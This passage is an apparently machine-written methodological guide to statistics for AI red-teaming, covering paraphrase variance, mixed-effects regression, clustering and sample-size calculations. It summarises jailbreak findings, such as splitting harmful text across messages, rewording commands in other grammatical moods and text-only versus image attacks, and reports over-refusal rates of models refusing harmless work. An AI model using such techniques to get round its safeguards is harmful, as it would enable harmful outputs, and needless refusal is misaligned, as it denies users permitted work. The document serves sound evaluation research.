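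The overall ranking averages over these opposite effects and over models that rarely refuse, so paraphrases can have little effect on average but large effects in particular models. The finding also comes from older models refusing harmless tasks, which is quite different from jailbreaking.

The share of variation due to prompts also depends on the outcome measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 responses to each. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but only 4% in their number. For originality, the interaction between model and prompt explained another 12%, and sampling variation 11%. The prompts included both minor edits and quite different strategies, so the 36% combines the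 effects of wording and framing. A red-teaming study could use the same design but vary wording and framing separately.

### Does safety carry over between equivalent prompts?

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, propose as a standard that a model that responds safely to one prompt should respond safely to every prompt with the same meaning. They tested models from 2023 and 2024 with the same harmful text, either in a single message or split over several. The average success rates were similar, 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several, but the two versions often succeeded on different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only in a single message.

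Some attacks would work in only one version even if the structure made no difference. If every attack had a 50% chance in each version, a third of those that worked in at least one would work only when split, and another third only in a single message. But chance would divide these mismatches about evenly, so a ratio of five to one suggests a real difference. Whether splitting helped or hurt the attacks depended on the model's output language. For Claude 3 Opus, splitting the text raised the success rate from 10% to 21% with one output language and lowered it from 36% to 10% with another.

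Grammar can have a large effect too. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and tested 16 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. They counted a request as a success if any of ten responses complied. The most effective form raised the success rate by amounts ranging from 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B.

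These figures compare the original with the highest of seven rates, and the highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high. But with 100 requests, this bias would typically add no more than about 7 points. The same form was also the worst for all 16 models, which is hard to explain by chance.

Klerings and colleagues traced part of the effect to training data in which most requests are commands. Inside Gemma 2 2B they found a feature that responds to commands, and strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered when the request was phrased in another form. Strengthening random features led to refusals only 18% of the time. Training on more varied grammar cut the worst-case attack success rate from 85% to 8%.

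Rewording a request can slightly change its meaning. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) addresses this with 108 sets of prompts given to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The model refused 29.6% of the prompts when the content was a statement and 8.3% when it was a question. Asking a question commits the user to less, so some drop may be reasonable. But when the user asked the question and then affirmed the content, the refusal rate rose only to 19.4%.

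When researchers can name and reproduce a difference between prompts, such as grammatical form, it is best to treat it as a factor with its own levels. Wording variation is the variation between prompts that remains after accounting for such factors, so it shrinks as a study identifies more of them.

### How many paraphrases to use

Adding new wordings helps much more than collecting more responses to the same wording. The table continues the invented example, with 2,000 responses per framing in every row.

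| Wordings per framing | Standard error of the gap between framings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 points |
| 2 | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 2.2 points |

With one wording, collecting 20,000 responses instead of 2,000 would leave the standard error at 11.8 points. A team with one wording also can't calculate this standard error, because it can't estimate how much results vary between wordings. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that few researchers would trust a brain-scanning study that compared five varied people with five others, yet many make the equivalent mistake when choosing the images or words to show participants.

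Five wordings per framing is a sensible minimum, and ten or more is better when the main claim is that one framing beats another. Five give only a rough estimate of the spread. In the example, the 95% interval for the standard deviation within a framing runs from about 6 to 16 points. The total number of responses can stay the same, so the extra work is mostly writing the paraphrases and checking that they mean the same thing.

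Someone who hasn't seen the results should check the paraphrases before testing starts, so that none is rejected because it failed. If a language model writes the paraphrases, they represent the wordings that model tends to produce, which may vary less than those of real attackers. Using several writers, human or machine, broadens the sample. The judge's instructions should stay fixed throughout, because *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording them also changes the verdicts.

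A paper should give the success rate for every wording, or at least the average and standard deviation for each framing. The range from lowest to highest is a poor substitute because it grows with the number of wordings tested. If the rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, five wordings will span about 19 points on average, and 20 wordings about 30 points.

An average over wordings can also hide inconsistent treatment of individual requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) reports that, for harmless prompts, an overall false-refusal rate can conceal contradictory decisions about paraphrases of the same request. For question-answering tests, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests reporting a model's average accuracy along with the shares of questions it answers correctly under every paraphrase and under at least one. A red-teaming study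 could likewise report the average success rate along with the shares of requests that succeed under every wording and under at least one. The share that succeed under at least one wording rises as a study adds wordings, much like a best-of-K rate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models were still producing new answers at the fifth paraphrase, so this share can be compared between studies only if they used the same number of wordings.

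## Which statistical model fits red-teaming data?

A table and a hand calculation are enough to separate the effect of wording from that of framing when a study has two framings and five wordings of each. A study that also varies the target model, the harm category and the human tester needs a logistic regression, which estimates all the effects together. The main decision is which terms to include in the regression.

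### Building the regression in steps

The simplest version has only main effects:

log-odds of success = b₀ + model + framing + category.

The constant b₀ is the log-odds when every factor is at its reference level. Each word stands for a set of coefficients, one for each level except the reference. In this version, a framing must multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every model.

In the earlier invented example, framing raised model A's rate from 10% to 50% and model B's from 30% to 40%. With equal numbers of responses in the four cells, a regression with only main effects predicts 18% without the framing and 42% with it for A, and 22% and 48% for B. Model A looks safer in both conditions, although its true rate with the framing is 10 points higher than B's.

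The next version adds interactions:

log-odds of success = b₀ + model + framing + category + model×framing + model×category.

Leaving out harm category, the regression for A and B becomes

log-odds of success = −2.20 + 1.35B + 2.20F − 1.76BF,

where B is 1 for model B and 0 for model A, and F is 1 with the framing and 0 without it. On model A, the framing adds 2.20 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 9. On model B it adds 2.20 − 1.76 = 0.44, which multiplies them by about 1.6. The regression now reproduces all four rates. The cost is a large number of coefficients. A study with eight models, five framings and 11 harm categories needs 21 for the main effects and another 98 for these two interactions.

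The full version adds random effects:

log-odds of success = (all the terms above) + request + paraphrase + tester.

- The request effect is how much more easily a base request succeeds than others in its category.
- The paraphrase effect is how much better one wording works than other wordings of the same framing.
- The tester effect is how much more successful one person's attacks are than another's.

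Each set of random effects follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the regression estimates its variance. Researchers can also add a random effect for each pairing of request and model to account for requests that are hard for one model and easy for another.

### Crossed and nested effects

Requests and models are crossed if every request goes to every model. Paraphrases are nested in framings because each paraphrase belongs to only one framing, such as a story or a stated purpose. If each tester writes their own prompts, the prompts are nested in testers. Nested items need unique labels, because if a team numbers the wordings of each framing from 1 to 5, the software may treat the first story wording and the first stated-purpose wording as the same item.

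When each condition has its own annotators, a study can't fully separate the effect of the condition from differences between annotators. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, nine annotators rated the English responses and nine others rated the Spanish ones, so annotators were nested in languages. A difference in average success between the languages could come from one panel being stricter. But a difference in strictness that applied equally to all attacks could not explain why role-play attacks were weaker in Spanish while some attacks with images were stronger.

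Repeated responses to one prompt are not independent, because they share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. Suppose a team sends 20 prompts 50 times each, and half of the 1,000 responses succeed. If the responses were independent, the standard error of the success rate would be 1.6 points. But if ten prompts always succeed and the other ten never do, the repeats add no information about other prompts, and the standard error is about 11 points. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that treating every run as independent in tests of AI agents also greatly understates the uncertainty.

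### A worked case with text and images

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 363 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was text only, and the other combined text with an image. The 726 prompts produced 2,904 responses, and 17 annotators gave 47,408 ratings of how harmful the responses were.

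The regression for attack success was

log-odds of success = b₀ + model + modality + model×modality + strategy + category + execution + prompt + annotator.

Strategy is the type of attack, such as role play, and execution is how the image and text work together. The last two terms are random effects.

The reference levels include GPT-4o and multimodal prompts. The coefficient for text-only prompts is 2.39, and its interactions are −1.23 for Claude, −2.21 for Pixtral and −3.39 for Qwen. Adding each interaction to 2.39 gives the effect of switching to text-only prompts for that model.

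| Model | Effect in log-odds | Odds ratio | Typical prompt, multimodal to text only | Observed rate, multimodal to text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.39 | 10.9 | 2.1% to 19.1% | 8% to 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | +1.16 | 3.2 | 1.6% to 4.9% | 7% to 14% |
| Pixtral 12B | +0.18 | 1.2 | 69.7% to 73.3% | 61% to 64% |
| Qwen VL Plus | −1.00 | 0.4 | 42.5% to 21.3% | 45% to 32% |

On GPT-4o, text-only prompts have a log-odds advantage of 2.39, which multiplies the odds by 11. Van Doren and Ford describe this as the advantage "overall", but the average over the four models is about 0.69, which doubles the odds. On Qwen, the effect is in the opposite direction.

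The interaction also changed with the next generation of models. When the same researchers later gave the same scenarios to GPT-5, its English success rates were 18.6% for multimodal prompts and 17.7% for text only, a gap of 0.9 points, compared with 22 points for GPT-4o.

### From coefficients to probabilities

The fourth column of the table gives the success rate for a prompt of average difficulty, whose random effect is zero. It differs from the observed rate in the other of the last two columns because the observed rate averages over all prompts. When most prompts fail, a few very effective ones raise that average a lot.

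Dividing the log-odds by √(1 + 0.346σ²) approximates this averaging, where σ² is the total variance of the random effects. The variance was 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for annotators, so the divisor is about 1.56. For GPT-4o's multimodal prompts, the log-odds of −3.84 become −2.47, or a rate of about 8%. That matches the observed rate, while the uncorrected 2.1% badly understates the risk. A paper should therefore state whether its predicted rates are for a typical prompt or for the average over prompts.

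A prompt variance of 3.67 is large, with a standard deviation of 1.92. If a typical prompt succeeds 20% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation easier succeeds 63% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation harder succeeds 3.5% of the time.

To express this variance as a share of the total, researchers need a variance for the randomness of a single yes-or-no outcome. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use the standard value of π²/3, or 3.29. Logistic regression is equivalent to adding random noise with this variance to a hidden score and counting a success whenever the sum is above zero. Prompts then account for 3.67/(3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29), or about half, of the total variance, and annotators account for 6%.

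Each scenario had its own request, wording and author, so this half, the prompt variance, combines differences between requests, wordings and testers. The regression has no separate effect for the 26 red teamers, and most of the design's prompts can't show whether a scenario succeeded because of its content or its author.

### The interactions it left out

The regression has no interaction between model and strategy or between model and harm category. It therefore assumes that role play multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on all four models. Every model received every prompt, so the researchers could have tested this assumption with their data. Comparisons between strategies are less reliable, because the red teamers chose a strategy for each scenario. If they tended to use role play for easier requests, role play will look more effective than it is.

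The regression also has no effect for the pairing of prompt and model, so it treats the roughly 16 ratings of each response as separate evidence about the model. If the annotators always agreed, the standard errors for models and modalities would be about four times too small. With standard errors four times larger, the interaction for Qwen would still be clearly significant (coefficient −3.39, published standard error 0.09), but the small difference between Claude and GPT-4o on multimodal prompts would not be (−0.28, published standard error 0.08).

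Other recent studies also leave out important interactions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) simulated conversations between chatbots and distressed users, with and without delusional beliefs. When the user had delusional beliefs, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed them in 41% of turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 5%. When the user did not, every model stayed below 6%. Delusional beliefs therefore raised Llama's rate by at least 30 percentage points more than they raised the other two models' rates, but the regression includes the chatbot only as a main effect.

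### Three ways to handle clusters

A cluster is a group of responses that may resemble each other, such as all the responses to one prompt. Researchers have three common ways to account for this similarity.

Cluster-robust standard errors are the simplest option. The researcher fits an ordinary logistic regression and keeps its coefficients, but recalculates the standard errors from the variation between clusters.

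Generalised estimating equations (GEE) use a working guess about how strongly responses within a cluster are correlated. Analysts usually pair them with cluster-robust standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the guess is wrong.

A mixed model represents the clusters with random effects. It can handle requests, paraphrases and testers at the same time, and it estimates how much results vary across each. But it depends on more assumptions, and it can overstate the precision of its estimates if the researcher leaves out an important random effect.

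A mixed model also gives different coefficients from the other two methods. In the multimodal study's mixed model, switching GPT-4o to text-only input multiplied the odds of success by 10.9 for any given prompt. The observed rates of 8% and 30%, which average over prompts, give an odds ratio of about 5. Both numbers are correct, but the first is the effect on a single prompt and the second is the change in the overall rate, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

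Cluster-robust standard errors and GEE both need many clusters, preferably several dozen. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) points out that mixed models can also be hard to fit to small datasets. With only a few models or prompts, no method can precisely estimate how much they vary.

### How the choice of cluster changes a result

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues compared refusals by Anthropic's models with refusals by all others, adjusting for the task and the level of risk. The odds of refusal were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models, but the 95% interval depended heavily on the choice of cluster.

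| Cluster | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 21.03 | 14.58 to 30.34 |
| Model | 21.03 | 5.70 to 77.55 |

In log-odds, the second interval is 3.6 times as wide as the first, which is the increase you would expect from cutting the data to about a thirteenth. The regression used 12,684 responses, but they came from only 18 models, four of them from Anthropic, and all of a model's responses share the same developer. Sending more prompts to the same 18 models can't show how another model would behave.

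The narrower interval suits a claim about these 18 models on similar prompts. The wider one suits a claim about Anthropic's models in general, and Weidener and colleagues call it the honest answer. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because one side of the comparison has only four models. Those four also seem to share a content filter, so they may provide less information than four unrelated models would.

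In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 automated attacks and found that attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. The instructions came from only five source templates, which differ in many other ways, so the evidence about examples and definitions is much weaker than one might expect from 22,500 attacks. Their mixed model has random effects for template, risk domain and target model but no interactions, so it assumes that an instruction has the same effect on all five target models.

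### Prompts that are hard only for some models

Weidener and colleagues report that differences between prompts account for only 2.2% of the variance in refusals, and conclude that a full mixed model is unnecessary. That figure seems low given their own estimates. They report a prompt variance of 0.405 in log-odds, which gives 0.405/(0.405 + 3.29), or 11%. Their Bayesian mixed model, with a prompt variance of 0.85 and a model variance of 2.70, gives 12%. The 2.2% may come from a calculation on a different scale.

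A more serious problem is that a share pooled over models can hide prompts that are hard only for some of them. Suppose one model refuses the first half of a list and answers the second half, and another does the reverse. Every prompt then has an average refusal rate of 50%, so the variance between prompts is zero, even though the prompt completely determines whether each model refuses.

*RefusalBench* contains milder versions of this pattern. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of prompts about writing analysis scripts and 57% of those about predicting a protein's structure. Three of the Anthropic models refused only 47–48% of the scripting prompts, at least 20 percentage points below their refusal rates for most design tasks. DeepSeek R1's refusals were negatively correlated with those of all four Anthropic models, though R1 refused so rarely that this result depends on few responses. The choice of prompts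 may therefore still matter for comparing models, despite the 2.2% figure.

A random effect for each pairing of prompt and model would measure this directly. The study collected five responses for every pairing, so the data could separate that effect from ordinary sampling variation, which a regression can't do with only one response per pairing.

These pairings also affect rankings more than a prompt's average difficulty does, because average difficulty is the same for every model and cancels when models are compared. Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 benchmarks for AI agents, in which each model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, rankings of model and scaffold combinations scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised those scores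 by at most 0.10. In red teaming, the attack method plays a similar role to the scaffold. A ranking of models under one attack can be very reliable but still be a poor guide to their ranking under others.

### Partial pooling

When a study has many cells with few responses in each, the separate success rates are noisy. Partial pooling reduces the noise by moving each cell's estimate towards the overall average, and further when the cell has less data. It is a compromise between using the separate rates and giving every cell the overall average, which would remove any real differences between cells.

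*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) describes a simple version in which the cells' success rates follow a Beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters act like extra successes and failures added to each cell. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, these parameters have their own probability distributions, and the data from all the cells help to estimate the parameters.

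Suppose the cells in an invented study average 20%, and their spread is equivalent to adding 4 successes and 16 failures to each.

| Successes in the cell | Raw rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6/30 = 20% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 9/30 = 30% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 54/120 = 45% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 4/30 = 13% |

With ten responses from a cell whose true rate is 20%, pooling cuts the standard error from 12.6 percentage points to 4.2. But if the second cell's true rate is 50%, the pooled estimate is 20 points too low, and its 95% interval, from about 15% to 47%, excludes the true rate. This error is serious in red teaming, where one unusually vulnerable combination may be what the testers are looking for. A team should report the raw counts next to the pooled rates and retest any cell that stands out, using new requests. Including known differences between models and framings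 in the regression also helps, because pooling then moves each cell's estimate towards the rate expected for its model and framing instead of the overall average.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has released free software for such analyses. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces the software and argues that partial pooling gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports this by comparing a hierarchical model with the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing whole clusters at random. The hierarchical model's estimates of how reasoning affected performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

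Stable estimates can still be inaccurate, because some of their stability comes from the prior, the distribution that researchers assume before they see the data. In one *HiBayES* example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The prior assumed that scores in different domains would typically vary by about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2 to 3 percentage points near 50%. The 8,025 answers easily overrode this prior, but with only 20 answers per domain, it would have pulled both scores most of the way to a common average. Simulating results from the prior before fitting the regression, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend, would reveal this problem.

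A prior can largely determine the result of a Bayesian analysis. In a simulation by Longjohn and colleagues, two models had identical scores on two large tasks, and model B got 15 more answers right out of 200 on a small one. A bootstrap showed no clear difference between the models. The Bayesian analysis correctly favoured model B, but largely because the researchers had already assumed in their priors that B was better. The priors were centred on 50% for model A and 52.5% for model B, and each carried as much weight as about 4,000 answers.

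*HiBayES* treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is also unsafe. Suppose attacks succeed on 200 of 1,000 requests to one model and 2 of 10 to another. The interval for the success rate is about 18% to 23% for the first model and about 6% to 51% for the second, so the rule would call them equivalent although the second might be twice as vulnerable. A better test is to calculate an interval for the difference between the two rates and check whether every value in it is small enough to ignore.

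### Cells with no successes

If an attack never succeeds in one cell, an ordinary logistic regression with interactions has no finite coefficient for that cell. The software may stop with an error or report an enormous coefficient and standard error. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) had this problem with a Claude model that had no successes in one condition, and it treats the large contrast for that model as a description of the data, not as an estimate of an effect. The same problem arises when the rate in a cell is 100%. Anthropic's models refused every dual-use prompt in *RefusalBench*, so the paper also gives the odds ratio without those prompts, which is 12.91 instead of 21.03.

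A prior or partial pooling keeps the estimate finite, but its value depends on the prior. For a cell with no successes in 50 responses, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives 1.9%, while the prior in the invented example above gives 5.7%. The bootstrap fails for such a cell because resampling 50 failures always produces 50 failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version of the bootstrap that adds an artificial cluster to the data so that the interval has some width.

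Reporting the upper limit for the cell directly is often clearer. In the *RefusalBench* test of system prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in all 60 responses to borderline prompts under each system prompt. The published interval for its true refusal rate starts at 94%, so the model might comply up to 6% of the time. But those 60 responses came from only 12 prompts. If the model always treats a given prompt the same way, the 60 responses amount to only 12 independent observations, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 24% for the compliance rate.

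## How many prompts does a comparison need?

If attacks succeed on 20% of requests to one model and 30% to another, a study needs about 290 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many jailbreak studies use fewer. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a standard benchmark, has 100 harmful requests, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used 50. Detecting an interaction usually takes more data, so a study just large enough to compare two models is often too small to show whether an attack affects them differently.

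### Deriving the sample size

If each model receives n prompts and the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the measured difference has a standard error of

SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true difference in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, the true difference δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

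n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For rates of 20% and 30%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290.

With 100 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 points, so a measured difference must exceed 11.9 points to be significant. Because the true difference is 10 points, a significant result would occur only 38% of the time.

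| True success rates | Prompts per model for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. The numbers in the last two rows are large because differences between rare outcomes are small in percentage points, even when one rate is double the other.

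### Why interactions need more

In a two-by-two study, N responses are split equally between four cells, and each response has variance σ². A main effect compares the two halves of the responses, so its variance is 2 × σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N. An interaction, defined as the difference between two differences, combines four cells of N/4 responses each, so its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times the total sample, and detecting one that is half as large takes sixteen times. With success rates around 25%, a study needs about 580 responses in total to detect a main effect of 10 points, 2,320 to detect an interaction of 10 points, and 9,290 to detect an interaction of 5 points.

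Some interactions are large enough to detect with few prompts. The invented models A and B, from the first two-by-two example, have an interaction of 30 points, which takes only about 70 prompts per cell to detect. Showing that their ranking reverses takes more, because both gaps between the models have to be significant. The smaller gap, 50% against 40% with framing, needs about 385 prompts per cell.

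In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack raised the success rate from 24% to 100% on Vicuna-7B and from 0% to 22% on Llama 2-7B, according to the judge model. The two increases differ by 54 points, an interaction more than six standard errors from zero even with 50 requests per cell. The paper does not claim that its differences are statistically significant, and many of the smaller ones probably aren't.

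### What repeated responses buy

Sampling several responses to each prompt is easier than writing new prompts, but responses to the same prompt tend to agree. If ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt and each prompt gets m responses, the variance of the success rate is larger than for independent responses by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

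With 10 responses to each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.6 between responses to the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The 1,000 responses therefore estimate one model's rate about as precisely as 1,000/6.4 ≈ 156 independent responses would.

| Responses to each of 100 prompts | Total responses | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 125 |
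| 5 | 500 | 147 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 156 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 166 |

However many responses the team collects, the equivalent number never exceeds 100/0.6, or 167.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid the need for repeats, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the estimate less precise. In one of his examples, the chance of a correct answer at normal temperature is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every other chance becomes 0%. This triples the variance between questions, which more repeats can't reduce.

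The design effect also applies to prompts that share a source, such as a jailbreak template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the design-effect formula, the second set was equivalent to 13 independent problems.

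Qiu also tested whether researchers can predict this loss before running a study. For the mathematics problems, the simple formula predicted that the standard deviation would rise 2.8-fold, but it rose 3.5-fold. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates and problems, and correcting for the limited supply raised it to 3.5. On a benchmark of software tasks, public results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the loss for a typical new system. A red team could plan in the same way if an earlier study using the same prompts released its results for each prompt.

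### Giving both models the same prompts

Giving both models the same prompts is a form of blocking, so differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel when the models are compared.

McNemar's test compares yes-or-no outcomes for two models given the same prompts. It uses only the prompts on which one model complies and the other refuses. If the models are equally vulnerable, either model is equally likely to be the one that complies on such a prompt.

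The test works the same way for two versions of a prompt. In the earlier blocking example, a framing turned 12 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 in 14 fair coin tosses is 1.3%. An unpaired test, which compares only the totals (40 and 50 successes out of 100), gives 16%.

If d is the share of prompts on which the models disagree, the required number of prompts is roughly

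n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

If two models have rates of 20% and 30% and their outcomes are unrelated, the outcomes differ on 38% of prompts, and the formula again gives 290 prompts. If the outcomes differ on only 20%, about 150 prompts are enough. Real models tend to agree. Among the 150 small models that Chang and colleagues tested, even those with different training data had weakness profiles that correlated at 0.78. A correlation of 0.6 between models' responses to the same prompt would cut the required number of prompts by almost half.

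Pairing also makes repeats more valuable. Miller gives a formula that covers both:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single response to a given prompt, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses per prompt. More responses per prompt reduce only the last two terms, but pairing has already made the first one small.

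The table shows the power to detect a difference between rates of 20% and 30% with 100 prompts per model. The calculations use assumed correlations of 0.6 between responses to the same prompt and 0.8 between the two models' underlying rates across prompts.

| | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 38% | 54% |
| Same prompts for both models | 62% | 98% |

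New prompts are still better than repeats if the team can write them. Under the same assumptions, one response to each of 1,000 prompts gives about a third of the variance of ten responses to each of 100 prompts.

Miller concludes from a worked example that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, enough to detect a difference of 3 points. The example has a small arithmetic error. Its assumptions give ω² = 1/12, not 1/9, so the required number is about 730 instead of 969. Most jailbreak benchmarks have far fewer prompts than either number.

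### Error bars for small tests

Miller recommends the usual 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval is too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

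For 20 successes in 100 prompts, the usual interval is 12.2% to 27.8% and the Wilson interval is 13.3% to 28.9%, so the choice hardly matters. For no successes in 100 prompts, the usual interval is 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%. Red teams often see no successes, so the Wilson interval is the safer default.

Ignoring clusters can be a much bigger mistake. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that monitor language models, avoids both problems. It uses Wilson intervals, widens them when prompts share a base request, and compares the leading systems with McNemar tests.

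### How a small study misleads

In the example of 20% against 30%, a study with 38% power would miss the 10-point gap 62% of the time. Readers who see no significant difference may then conclude that the models are equally safe.

The studies that do find a difference are also misleading. With 100 prompts per model, a gap is significant only if it exceeds 11.9 points, so every significant result in favour of the safer model exaggerates the true gap of 10 points. The calculation below shows how the exaggeration grows as the true gap shrinks. It assumes that each model receives 100 different prompts and that the safer model has a true success rate of 20%.

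| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant gap | Significant results that favour the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 38% | 16.1 points | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 14% | 14.5 points | 2% |
| 2 points | 6% | 13.6 points | 16% |

If the true gap is 2 points, significant results overstate it almost sevenfold on average, and about one in six makes the less safe model look safer. The average significant gap is similar in every row because the sample size sets the threshold for significance, so a reader who sees only the published 14-point gap can't tell which row it came from.

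In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to mathematics problems and used ten prompts to check whether it still refused harmful requests. The refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points, a difference of one prompt. The drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Three replicates of the check then gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, of which only the −11.5-point change was significant. Publishing that result alone would have suggested that this kind of training damages safety. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change is smaller than about 11 points.

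Researchers can warn readers that a study may miss small differences by reporting its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference it would detect with 80% power. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on 45 paired scenarios per condition, marks statistically significant results that are smaller than this minimum because they are likely to be exaggerated. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* reports minimum detectable effects of 6 to 10 points for its main set of 313 prompts. On a second set of 119 prompts, the attack success rate fell by 6 points, less than the minimum detectable effect of 13.1. The paper therefore describes the second result as pointing in the same direction as the first, but not as a confirmed replication.

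### How large are published studies?

No published audit appears to have counted the sample sizes used in jailbreak papers, but audits of their statistics suggest that few researchers calculate power in advance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo et al., 2025) reviewed 40 papers on language-model safety and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse attack success rates. That figure is generous, because it counts descriptive measures such as precision and recall as statistical methods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals.

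The pattern extends beyond safety. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The closest thing to an audit of sample size is *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which reports the power of eight widely used test sets. The power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% was 22.6% with AdvBench's 520 prompts, 18.7% with HarmBench's 400, and 59.3% with the 2,100 questions of the largest set. Half of the sets had enough power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%. These results depend largely on the assumed harm rates, so they don't show that the test sets are too small for every purpose.

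For strong attacks, a few hundred prompts can be enough. *GuidedBench* (2025) justifies using 200 prompts by noting that its 95% intervals average 6.2 points in width and that attacks usually differ by more than 10 points. It reports statistical power of over 90%. If each attack is tested on different prompts, that is correct for comparing yes-or-no success rates of 5% and 15%, where power is about 92%, but power falls to 64% for rates of 20% and 30%.

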